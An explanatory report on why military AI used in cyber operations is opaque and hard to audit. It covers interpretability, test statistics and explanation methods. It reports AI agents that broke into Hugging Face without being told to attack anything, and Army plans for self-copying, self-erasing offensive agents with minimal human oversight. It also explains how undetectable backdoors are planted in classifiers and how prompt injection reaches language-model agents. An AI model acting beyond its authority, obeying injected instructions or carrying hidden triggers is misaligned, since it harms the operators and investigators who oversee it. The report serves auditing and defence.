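# Opacity and Auditing of Military AI in Cyber Operations

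## What opacity means and where armed forces use AI in cyber operations

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to watch their computer networks for intruders, to respond to them and, increasingly, to help break into the networks of others. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that people cannot tell how or why they reached a given output. The cause may be the kind of model inside the system, the secrecy around it, or the scale and speed at which it works. Opacity is a problem both for the soldier who has minutes to decide whether an automated action should stand and for whoever investigates afterwards. That investigation depends on auditability, which means that someone other than the operator can later establish what a system did, on what inputs, under whose authority and, as far as possible, why.

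### Offence and defence

Offensive cyber operations are attacks on someone else's systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives the US Department of Defense's definition, which is operations that project power by applying force in and through cyberspace. A team gets in through a software flaw or a stolen password, moves from machine to machine, and then produces an effect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine* (2014) excerpts older doctrine that allows for two kinds of effect: making a target unavailable to a chosen degree for a chosen time, or altering and controlling the adversary's information. Some of this work now involves AI. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025) reported that the company Twenty, which uses AI to speed up break-ins, had signed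 contracts worth up to $12.6 million to help the US military. Biddle's *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026) published plans for an Army programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would find targets on an enemy network, copy themselves to nearby devices and then erase themselves. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) noted that the project's public page specifies "minimal human oversight", though nobody outside the programme knows whether a working tool exists.

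Defensive operations protect a force's own networks and those of its friends. Most of the work is collecting logs, spotting suspicious logins, blocking traffic, isolating infected machines and repairing the flaws that let intruders in. Defence and offence also need different approval. In the US doctrine that The Lightning Press' *Cyberspace Operations* reprints, standing orders cover most security work and the first defensive steps inside the military's own network, whereas action in foreign cyberspace needs separate authority for each mission. An automated system that acts inside the home network can therefore act many times a night under an order signed long before. The US is putting money into both defence and offence. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that 2026 was the first year in which US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters for these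 operations, had dedicated funding for AI. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reported that Army Cyber Command already has AI agents on the Army's network, with people checking their work.

### Three families of system

Automated cyber operations do not have to use machine learning. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which programs found, repaired and exploited software flaws with no human help. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) recount in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that the contestants relied mainly on methods engineers had written out, such as feeding a program masses of malformed input until something broke, and that these methods did not carry over to software outside the contest's formats. The question of opacity arises mostly with systems that use machine learning.

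An intrusion detector is a model that scores network or computer activity as benign or malicious. It uses records of which machine contacted which, when, how much data moved, and which programs ran. The score alone changes nothing on the network. Someone sets a threshold above which a score becomes an alert, and an analyst or a simple rule then determines the response. The Army's Panoptic Junction is a system of roughly this kind. AFCEA (2026), an association for military communications, quoted Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, who said in August 2026 that the system was good at identifying potential threats and asked "how do we now allow that to take action". *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, a later article in The Vanguard USA, reports that Pugh put its detection success at roughly 90 percent. That figure is hard to use without the rate of false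 alarms, which matters a great deal once an alert can trigger an action by itself.

An automated defender is a system that chooses defensive actions, such as isolating a computer. It is often trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays through simulated attacks many times and a numerical reward strengthens the choices that turned out well. The system takes in a description of the network's current state, typically a fixed-length list of numbers, and outputs one action from a fixed menu. The model selects that action using its policy, the learned mapping from states to actions. Dotterrer and colleagues, who work at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, judge such systems good at fast tactical choices like containment and firewall changes, but poor at tasks that need context or on networks unlike those in training. They also point out that popular simulators give the defender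 complete information about the network, while real defenders work with partial, noisy and late information.

A language-model agent is a large language model that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with software tools. The model receives text, such as the task, logs and tool results, and produces text that includes commands for other software to execute. The results return to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats. The model may also write out its working before it acts or answers, which is called its chain of thought. It is harder here to say where the decision is made, because a choice at step forty may depend on a line of text that arrived at step three, and that line may come from an enemy. Dotterrer and colleagues stress that a language model processes commands and data as one stream, with no principled way of telling them apart, so an attacker can plant instructions in material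 that the agent is only supposed to read. Agents can also go wrong without an attacker's help. In July 2026, agents that nobody had told to attack anything broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

The families are sometimes used together. A defender may take a detector's score as an input, and a language-model agent may write the summary that the person on duty reads.

### Weights, activations and written rules

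An engineer might write a firewall rule that blocks a computer's outgoing traffic if the computer contacts more than fifty new addresses in a minute between 22:00 and 06:00. A reviewer can read the rule, notice that the nightly backup would trigger it, and add an exception. If the rule blocks a computer's traffic, the reviewer can find the reason by reading the rule.

A neural network has no such line to read. It is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and two sorts of number matter in it. Weights are the numbers that training has fixed and that stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes one input. Take a single unit with three inputs: the volume of outgoing traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, a 1 if it is night, and a 1 if the destination is new. Suppose training has produced weights of 1.5, 0.4 and 2.0 and a constant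 of −2.5. A night-time transfer to a new address with traffic at 0.8 then gives

(1.5 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 1) + (2.0 × 1) − 2.5 = 1.1

In a common design, the unit leaves a positive result unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so its activation here is 1.1. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−1.1), converts this to a score of about 0.75.

Anyone can see from this toy model's weights that a new destination counts most and the hour hardly matters. But real networks have thousands to billions of weights. These are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs, so beyond the first layer the numbers no longer correspond to anything a person has named. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs come close to the right answers or the simulated defence earns a high reward. To add an exception for the nightly backup,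 engineers have to retrain the model or put a written rule around it.

Access to a model therefore does not guarantee understanding of it. Black-box access shows only a system's inputs and outputs, while white-box access adds the weights and activations. An expert with white-box access may be able to print every number and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Written rules can also be hard to understand when ten thousand of them interact, and some learned models, such as short decision trees, are easy to follow.

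### A server goes dark at 02:00

Later arguments use an invented case in which an automated defender on a military network isolates a logistics server at 02:00. This delays a supply convoy, because the server holds its movement orders. Shortly before the server was isolated, an unusual amount of data had left it. An intruder may have been copying files, or the logistics staff's own software may have been sending load lists to the depots.

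Both parts of the case are plausible. Hull (2026), in *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training*, describes an Army team rehearsing the defence of such networks, because commanders cannot move or supply their forces if those networks are disrupted. The Army's Project Griffin is meant to produce agents that analyse sensor data and carry out defensive actions themselves. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) lists an automated audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function among the project's requirements. Griffin is still a pilot, worth a combined $2.6 million to Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*.

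Three people have to deal with what happened, and they need different things.

- The duty operator has minutes. The operator needs to know what the defender did, what evidence it acted on, what else depends on the server, and whether reconnecting it would let an intruder back in. A track record on similar alarms would help too.
- The commander has perhaps an hour, and little use for model internals. Garrett (2026), in *Speed as a Weapon*, an Army account of what commanders ask for after an intrusion, names the threat, the operational impact and the options for counter-attack. Here the commander must also decide whether the convoy can leave on paper orders, and whether the defender should keep its authority for the rest of the night.
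- The investigator arrives weeks later and has time, but only the evidence that somebody kept. The investigator needs the exact inputs, the model version, the threshold and who set it, the order under which the system was acting, and any sign that an attacker had tampered with the inputs. The last task is to establish whether the reason given on the night was the real one.

The operator's position is the most exposed. An operator with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, would leave the server offline even if the logistics staff rang to say that the traffic was theirs. An operator who reflexively distrusted the system would put the server back online even with an intruder inside. The operator needs calibrated trust, which means relying on the system only as far as it is reliable for the task at hand. Dotterrer and colleagues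 argue that operators and agents cannot develop this kind of teamwork unless the operators understand why an agent acted. Their paper is based on expert discussion and a reading of the literature, so this is better treated as an informed claim than as a finding.

### Where the opacity comes from

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), written with civilian systems such as spam filters and credit scoring in mind, made an early division of opacity into deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which people apply them. For military networks, a somewhat different division works better, into the model's nature, secrecy, and scale and speed. Technical illiteracy is not a separate source in this division, because training can reduce it and even specialists cannot fully read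 the model. Scale belongs with speed rather than with the algorithm, because volume alone can hide the workings of a readable system.

Dotterrer and colleagues attribute the opacity of reinforcement-learning defenders to the model itself, because its policy is stored in numerical weights that are difficult to interpret. They add that a wrong action may disrupt friendly systems or open a gap for the enemy.

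Military AI can be secret because it is classified or because it is proprietary, and a system bought from a company can be both. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), the basic US doctrine on the subject, was public, but its successor is available only to people with a Defense Department access card, as DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* reported. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in military AI, accepts that too much openness about how a system functions could show an adversary how to poison its data or interfere with it. An offensive agent built on the ECHOTRIBBLE plan would report home as little as possible and destroy itself when finished. Unless its makers arranged otherwise, much of the evidence of what it did would be lost, which would hinder the Army's own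 investigators as much as the enemy's.

Scale and speed can also make a system opaque. A firewall that blocks ten thousand connections an hour is opaque in practice to the one person on shift, even if its rules are readable. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, argues that if a human reviewer redoes the machine's work, most of the machine's benefit is lost, and if not, the reviewer's purpose is unclear. The article cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The figures are civilian and the article favours faster automation, but military networks run much of the same software.

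Each source of opacity needs a different remedy. A security clearance would only get the investigator of the 02:00 case past the secrecy. Better records and more staff would help with the volume, but neither these nor a clearance would make the model's weights understandable. Even a breakthrough in interpreting weights wouldn't help an investigator who isn't allowed to see them.

### Interpretability, explanation, traceability, auditability

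Official texts often use these words interchangeably, or use "transparency" for all of them. Marijan found that for some governments transparency means disclosing how they test and evaluate their systems, and for others it means only that their own commanders understand what they are using. Researchers haven't settled on definitions either. The technical literature that Marijan reviews uses "interpretability" to mean an operator's understanding of how a model works, which is broader than the sense needed here.

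Interpretability, in the narrower sense, is understanding a model by examining its internal computations. For the 02:00 case, it would mean finding which of the defender's activations led to "isolate". That takes white-box access and a specialist, and nobody will do it during the night shift.

An explanation is an account of a decision given to a person, such as the message "Isolated because of abnormal outgoing traffic" on an operator's screen. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches the computation that produced the decision. One common technique, which Marijan describes, trains a second, simpler model to imitate the opaque model's outputs and then takes the reasons from that simpler model. The resulting explanation is an approximation, and some scholars call what it provides an "ersatz understanding". A rough explanation that is usually right can serve an operator well, but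 an investigator who mistakes it for the cause may blame the wrong thing.

Traceability is the existence of records that link a decision to its data, model version, settings and responsible people. Keeping these records requires no insight into the model. A good log could show that a particular version of the defender received a score of 0.91 against a threshold of 0.85 that a named officer had set in March, and that the server went offline four seconds later, but it would not show why the score was 0.91.

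Auditability requires that log and an independent person who is allowed to see it and able to test its contents, for instance by running the same inputs through the same version of the model again. Armed forces may struggle to decide who that person could be. Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, to a military's own operators, from external transparency, to other states and the public, and considers thorough outside audits of military AI unlikely. If that is right, the investigator of the 02:00 case will probably be a cleared official from another office of the same government, and will see only what the force and its suppliers agreed to keep.

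## Theory: why the computations resist inspection and what testing can prove

Suppose the investigator of the 02:00 case has the automated defender's weights, its activations from that night, and a specialist to study them. In a large network, there is usually no single number for the specialist to find that stands for "someone is copying files". A toy network with two units can show why.

### Why the weights do not give reasons

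A network can spread one concept over many units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes a concept as a direction among the activations, meaning a fixed mixture of many units' values. In some layers the individual units have no special standing, so a single weight there means little by itself. An engineer could scramble such a layer's activations with a reversible formula and build the reverse formula into the next layer's weights. The activations and those weights would change, but the network would behave exactly as before.

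Networks also tend to have more concepts to keep track of than units to hold them. Superposition means storing more concepts than there are units, so that each unit serves several. Take two units and three concepts, each with its own pair of activations:

- heavy upload: (1, 0)
- new destination: (−0.5, 0.87)
- late hour: (−0.5, −0.87)

When several concepts are present, the model multiplies each concept's pair of numbers by how strongly that concept is present, then adds the results. A light upload, at a third of full strength and with no other concepts present, gives (0.33, 0). A full-strength upload with the other two concepts at two-thirds strength also gives (0.33, 0), because the first unit is 1 − 0.33 − 0.33 = 0.33 and the second is 0.58 − 0.58 = 0. The light upload is probably harmless and the other looks like theft, but later layers and the specialist receive the same two numbers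 for both. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) works through the same arithmetic with colours, where a dark red and a salmon produce identical activations.

Training can still favour this arrangement, because most concepts are absent most of the time. If at most two of the three concepts ever occur together, each pair of activations can be interpreted in only one way. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data to store five concepts in two units. When the concepts were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. It kept four when each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, and all five at 90 percent. The researchers say it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

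Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove conditions under which the concepts active in a network can be recovered from its activations. If concepts occur at random, the number active at once can grow almost in proportion to the number of units. If recovery must be guaranteed for every possible combination, the limit grows only with the square root of the number of units. For 10,000 units and 100,000 concepts, the formulas give roughly 870 and 100, leaving out constants. The lower figure applies when an attacker chooses the combination. Both proofs also assume that the person inspecting the network already knows which activations belong to which concept. Nobody has that list for a trained network, though sparse autoencoders are a technique for estimating it. The number of concepts models use is also poorly understood, according to *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024).

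A network without any superposition can be hard to read too, because its behaviour depends on how inputs combine. Suppose a detector should raise an alert for a large upload when no backup is due, which may be theft, and also for a scheduled backup with no large upload, which may mean that someone has disabled the backup. Let U be 1 if there is a large upload and B be 1 if a backup is due. Two units that replace negative results with zero can do the job:

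first unit = U + B

second unit = U + B − 1

score = first unit − (2 × second unit)

The score is 1 for a large upload alone or a backup alone, 0 for neither, and 2 − 2 = 0 for both. Although all the weights are visible, no single weight shows whether a large upload counts for or against an alert, because that depends on the backup. The upload raises the score from 0 to 1 when no backup is due and lowers it from 1 to 0 when one is. These four cases are easy to check by hand, but a detector with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs of inputs that might interact in this way, and about 166 million triples.

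### What a clean test record proves

Testers can count a model's mistakes without looking inside it. If a system fails at an unknown rate p, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate of a system that passes every test. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of doing so.

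Three thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.1 percent. If the defender makes 10,000 decisions a day, that is up to 10 errors a day on average. The true figure may be zero, but 3,000 tests can't establish that. Lowering the bound to one error a day would take 30,000 clean tests, and lowering it to one a year would take about 11 million. A single failure among the original 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16 percent.

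The tests have to be independent, and someone has to know the right answer to each. A contractor who replays 30 recorded intrusions 100 times each has run 3,000 tests but has only about 30 independent results. Even if the system passes them all, its failure rate could still be almost 10 percent. A system can also pass for the wrong reasons, which is both a statistical and a legal problem. If every simulated attack in the test set came from the same range of addresses, a detector could score perfectly by recognising the range. William Boothby, a former deputy director of Royal Air Force legal services, raises the legal question in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He asks whether good test results are enough when a system may be reaching right answers by a logic that later produces disastrous ones.

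The bound also holds only for inputs like the ones in the tests. Suppose the logistics staff install new software that sends load lists to the depots at night, and the defender mistakes every transfer for theft. If these transfers account for 1 percent of its decisions, it now makes 100 errors a day, which the 3,000 clean tests could not have revealed because they were run before the installation. Retraining the defender doesn't make the old bound valid again, because it produces a different model that hasn't been tested. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that moving a defender trained by reinforcement learning to a network of another size or structure usually means retraining it. Military networks change often enough that this would be needed repeatedly.

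An attacker breaks the assumption more thoroughly, because the 0.1 percent is a rate over ordinary traffic and an attacker has no reason to send ordinary traffic. At that rate, an attacker with a copy of the detector to practise on would need about 1,000 random tries on average to find an input that fools it, and fewer with a clever search. The attacker can then reuse that input, so the detector may fail every time against this attacker while still performing very well on average.

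### Undetectable backdoors

The attacker may even have built the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. The model performs well, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any input slightly so that the model gives the answer the company wants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the doctored model from an honestly trained one. The paper's example is a bank's loan model. A military equivalent would be an intrusion detector whose maker can disguise stolen files as routine traffic by changing a few bytes.

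The proof covers every classifier when the customer has only black-box access. It relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody else can feasibly forge one. The dishonest company adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier and treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. When the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier. On all other inputs, the doctored model gives exactly the same answers as the original classifier, so a customer would have to forge a signature to find a difference. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

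Random tests have no realistic chance of finding such a trigger. A tester running 10,000 random inputs a day would need about five trillion years, on average, to hit even a trigger of only 64 specific bits.

Someone with white-box access to this doctored model's code might notice the signature check, which is not hidden in the basic construction, but still could not produce an input that triggers it.

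Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that some backdoors stay hidden from a customer who has all the weights and the training data. This result is much narrower, applying to networks with one hidden layer whose first weights are random numbers that training doesn't change. The company draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern, and telling them apart from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. One version relies on lattice problems, which also underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The company tampers only with the random-number generator, so it can use the customer's data and follow the agreed training procedure exactly. This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version because the company activates it by adding the same key to every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after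 the change can subtract one from the other to get the key and reuse it.

Training adjusts every layer of most modern networks, and the 2022 paper does not prove that a backdoor in such a network can be hidden from white-box inspection. It calls the random-number construction a proof of concept and leaves open whether the backdoor would survive further training. The theorems are about classifiers, so they apply better to an intrusion detector than to a language-model agent. They also give no estimate of how many models in use contain a backdoor.

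### Extensions and defences

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to some deep networks. The proof still requires a random first layer that training never changes, and limits on how far the later layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs. The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, so a model could in principle give malicious traffic almost the same output as harmless traffic. The paper also reports that in one of the 2022 white-box constructions, someone without the key can efficiently fool the model at least as well as the key holder can, so the company gained little from that backdoor even though the customer couldn't detect it.

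An enemy who can only contaminate the training data is weaker than a supplier who controls the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training can learn the rule from those labels, a defender with white-box access and equally many labelled examples can run the same training and recover it. If the rule is too hard for training to learn, the attacker can't install it. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using inputs made of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on one secret position, the poisoned models followed the rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85 to 93 percent. When it depended on a secret mixture of all 16, both stayed at about 50 percent, the accuracy of guessing.

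Getting the labelled examples is the hard part. They might come from teams that attack the system on purpose or from analysis after an incident, but an investigator with only one incident would start with very few. Kaneko also used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers. The tool worked for rules requiring up to eight separate strings of text, with some extra examples, but mostly failed at ten.

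It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see. Suppose the correct score rises in a straight line with the amount of traffic, and a suspicious input has a traffic value of 8. Because an attacker may have planted a false answer at 8, the defender queries the model at random points elsewhere, say 2 and 4, gets scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and extends the line to estimate a score of 0.8 at 8. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of an occasional bad answer. However, extending the line magnifies small errors. If each answer in this example is off by 0.01, the estimate can be off by 0.05.

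The method needs only black-box access and does not depend on the supplier's honesty, but Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove it for cases where the true answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of functions that includes decision trees of limited depth. The proof also requires knowing how the inputs are distributed. Neither condition is safe to assume for traffic on a military network. Simpler defences, such as averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input, fail if the attacker has corrupted the answers to all the inputs near it.

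*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) models backdoor defence as a game in which the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Some kinds of function are easier to defend than to learn from scratch, but no efficient defence exists for kinds broad enough to include obfuscated programs, which are scrambled so that they still run but nobody can work out what they do.

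### Models that people can read

If the true answers follow a simple rule, a force might do better to train its own simple model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that developers of high-stakes systems should use models that people can read. One of her objections to explaining an opaque model afterwards is that an explanation that matched the model on every input would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the opaque model. An explanation that doesn't match is wrong for some inputs, and the person relying on it may not know which ones.

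She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. In her best-known example, a civilian one, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use. She reasons that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably readable. She accepts that finding it can take more expert work and computation.

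Some cyber data supports her. Sharafaldin, Lashkari and Ghorbani (2018), in *Toward Generating a New Intrusion Detection Dataset and Intrusion Traffic Characterization*, staged five days of normal and malicious traffic on a civilian test network and summarised each connection in a row of figures, such as its duration and packet sizes. A decision tree scored 0.98 and a small neural network 0.76 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Staged attacks may be easier to separate than real ones, and a more carefully tuned neural network might have closed the gap. A tree with thousands of branches is also too large to follow in practice, even though each rule can be read. Still, anyone who wants to use an opaque model on this kind of table should have to show what it adds.

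Readable models do worse when the input is text or a long sequence. Some malicious software contacts its controllers through web addresses that an algorithm generates each day. *Predicting Domain Generation Algorithms with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Woodbridge, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network trained to read addresses letter by letter. It caught 90 percent of the generated addresses with one false alarm per 10,000 genuine ones, about a twentieth of the rate for comparable methods. On a network that looks up a million genuine addresses a day, the model would raise about 100 false alarms and the comparable methods about 2,000, which few commanders would accept in order to have a model they could read.

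Military use also raises an objection that doesn't come up in Rudin's civilian examples. An intruder who obtains a short list of rules knows exactly how to stay below each threshold. Opacity gives only limited protection, because an intruder with a copy of an opaque model can still search it for weaknesses, though with more effort. A mixed design seems sensible, in which a neural network scores the addresses and written rules determine what the defender may do with the score. The reviewer can then at least see that no score alone is enough to disconnect a logistics server.

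### When systems feed one another

In the 02:00 case, the defender may have acted on a detector's score, and a language-model agent may have written the summary on the operator's screen. Boothby asks whether linking such systems creates an "un-explainability" that nobody can penetrate, even if each system can be explained individually. He doesn't answer, but some of the mechanism is easy to work out.

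If a defensive system isolates any server that its detector scores above 0.85, a score of 0.84 leaves the server online and a score of 0.86 cuts it off, although the two scores reflect nearly the same judgement. Once the server is cut off, other machines repeatedly try to reach it and, when they fail, try new addresses. The detector scores this as suspicious, and the system isolates some of those machines too. Every component has worked as intended. Explaining the last isolation as "repeated connections to new addresses" would be accurate but would omit that the system's first isolation caused those connections.

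Results from testing systems separately can't simply be combined either. If three systems each fail on at most 0.1 percent of inputs, the chance that at least one fails is at most 0.3 percent, but only if each bound holds for the inputs that the other systems actually send. Separate testing rarely establishes that. If each system has five versions in service, testing them together means covering 125 combinations, which takes 375,000 tests at 3,000 per combination. Updating one system then creates 25 new, untested combinations.

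The summary adds a further difficulty because the language-model agent that writes it receives only the score and the action, not the activations behind them. Any reason it writes is therefore an inference from outside, however fluent. If different companies supplied the three systems, perhaps nobody has white-box access to all of them.

### From theorems to a fielded system

Theory is more useful for refuting claims about a fielded system than for supporting them. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and its supplier offers 3,000 clean tests as proof that it makes no more than one error a year. Those tests support only a limit of about 3,650 errors a year. A supplier also can't show by black-box testing alone that a model has no backdoor, however many tests it runs. The same theorem doesn't imply that a backdoor is likely. The likelihood depends on who trained the model, who had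 access to the data and what they stood to gain.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that a customer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The approach suits a supplier who only rents out computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the customer is paying for the supplier's expertise, as a force buying a finished detector usually is. A force that trains its own models with its own random numbers avoids the risk of a dishonest supplier, but it still has to worry about poisoned data.

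The mathematics of superposition shows that a neural network can store concepts in a form that simple inspection doesn't reveal. It doesn't show how much a given model of network traffic does this, so finding out how hard a particular detector is to read requires examining it.

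## Computer experiments: explaining intrusion detectors and automated defenders

Researchers can study how a particular model works by changing its inputs and recording how the output changes, or by tracing one output back through the weights and activations. For intrusion detectors, both approaches usually produce feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each input, or feature, contributed to the score. One such feature is the volume of outgoing traffic. The experiments below come from universities and civilian institutes and use public datasets or simulated networks.

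### Dividing a score among the features

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are two common attribution methods that need only black-box access. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure they share. The software makes copies of one input, each with a random selection of features set to zero, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, in which each feature that is present adds a fixed amount, and these amounts are the explanation. When fitting the formula, LIME gives more weight to copies that more closely resemble the original input. SHAP weights the copies so that the amounts are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players.

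For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of features that excludes i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present. The sum runs over every such set. The result equals the average change in the score when feature i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

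Take a detector with two features, a heavy upload and a new destination, and an alarm threshold of 0.5. It scores 0.1 with neither feature, 0.3 with the upload alone, 0.2 with the new destination alone and 0.9 with both. If the upload comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3. If it comes second, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9. The same reasoning applies to the destination:

upload = (0.2 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.45

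new destination = (0.1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.35

The two values add up to 0.8, which is exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. But a detector that behaves quite differently can have the same Shapley values. Call the one above the two-clue detector, because it raises an alarm only when both features are present, and compare it with a one-clue detector:

| Features present | Two-clue detector | One-clue detector |
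|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Heavy upload only | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| New destination only | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of the upload | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shapley value of the destination | 0.35 | 0.35 |

If the logistics staff in the 02:00 case called to say that the unfamiliar address belongs to a new depot, an operator looking at the SHAP values would naturally subtract 0.35 from 0.9, get 0.55 and keep the alarm active. That is correct for the one-clue detector, but the two-clue detector's score would fall to 0.3, and there would no longer be a reason to isolate the server.

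LIME can make the same mistake, but the error in its fit reveals it. If LIME weights all four cases equally, its formula also gives the upload 0.45 and the destination 0.35 for both detectors. The formula reproduces all four of the one-clue detector's scores exactly but misses each of the two-clue detector's scores by 0.125. For example, it predicts 0.775 for the two-clue detector when both features are present. Software that displayed this error next to the attributions would warn the operator that the features work in combination.

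Treating a feature as absent can also create unrealistic inputs. A connection that lasted ten minutes and moved no data may never occur on a real network, so the model's score for it reflects nothing that the model learned in training. Exact Shapley values are also infeasible to compute for most detectors. One detector in the 2019 tests had 135 features, which would require about 4 × 10⁴⁰ scores, so the software has to use a sample.

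### How well the explanations held up

Warnecke and colleagues tested six attribution methods on four neural networks. Two detected malicious Android apps, one detected malicious PDF files, and one looked for security flaws in source code. None analyzed network traffic, so the results apply to intrusion detectors only by analogy.

Three of the methods, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, were black-box. LEMNA was designed for security models and fits several simple formulas instead of one. The other three, Gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), were white-box. Gradients measures how much the score would change after a tiny change in each feature, which fails where the score has levelled off. If a detector's score rises with upload volume until the volume reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, an upload of 0.8 gets no credit, although it produced the whole score. Integrated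 Gradients avoids this by adding up the changes along a path from an empty input to the real one. The survey *SoK* (2022) gives levelling-off as the reason for the method. LRP starts from the output and distributes it backwards through the layers, keeping the total the same at each layer.

The researchers measured faithfulness by deleting the features that a method ranked highest and recording how quickly the score fell. If the explanation had picked out what the model relied on, the score should drop fast. They measured stability by running each method three times on the same input and counting how many of the top features recurred. The averages over the four networks were:

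| Method | Access | Average score as top features are deleted (lower is better) | Share of top features that recur | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Black-box | 0.82 | 0.28 | 4.8 |
| LEMNA | Black-box | 0.70 | 0.29 | 180 |
| LIME | Black-box | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Gradients | White-box | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| LRP | White-box | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | White-box | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.3 |

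SHAP came last on both measures. On the network that read the raw code of Android apps, repeated runs of SHAP had less than 1% of their top fifty features in common. An investigator who ran it twice on the inputs from 02:00 and got two different explanations might suspect tampering, even though random sampling alone caused the difference.

The white-box methods are perfectly stable because they involve no random sampling, so their stability is not evidence that their answers are right. In the deletion test, removing an input's main features may make it unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. The ranking of the methods also changes with the system under test. *SoK* reports that LEMNA may do worse than LIME and SHAP on security tasks, yet LEMNA beat SHAP in the deletion test on three of the four networks.

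The methods sometimes contradicted each other. One code sample contained a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold. Integrated Gradients attributed the detection to the command that filled a block of memory. LIME attributed it to a later command that copied the block, and counted the filling command as evidence against a flaw. A programmer would look for the flaw in different places depending on which explanation they relied on.

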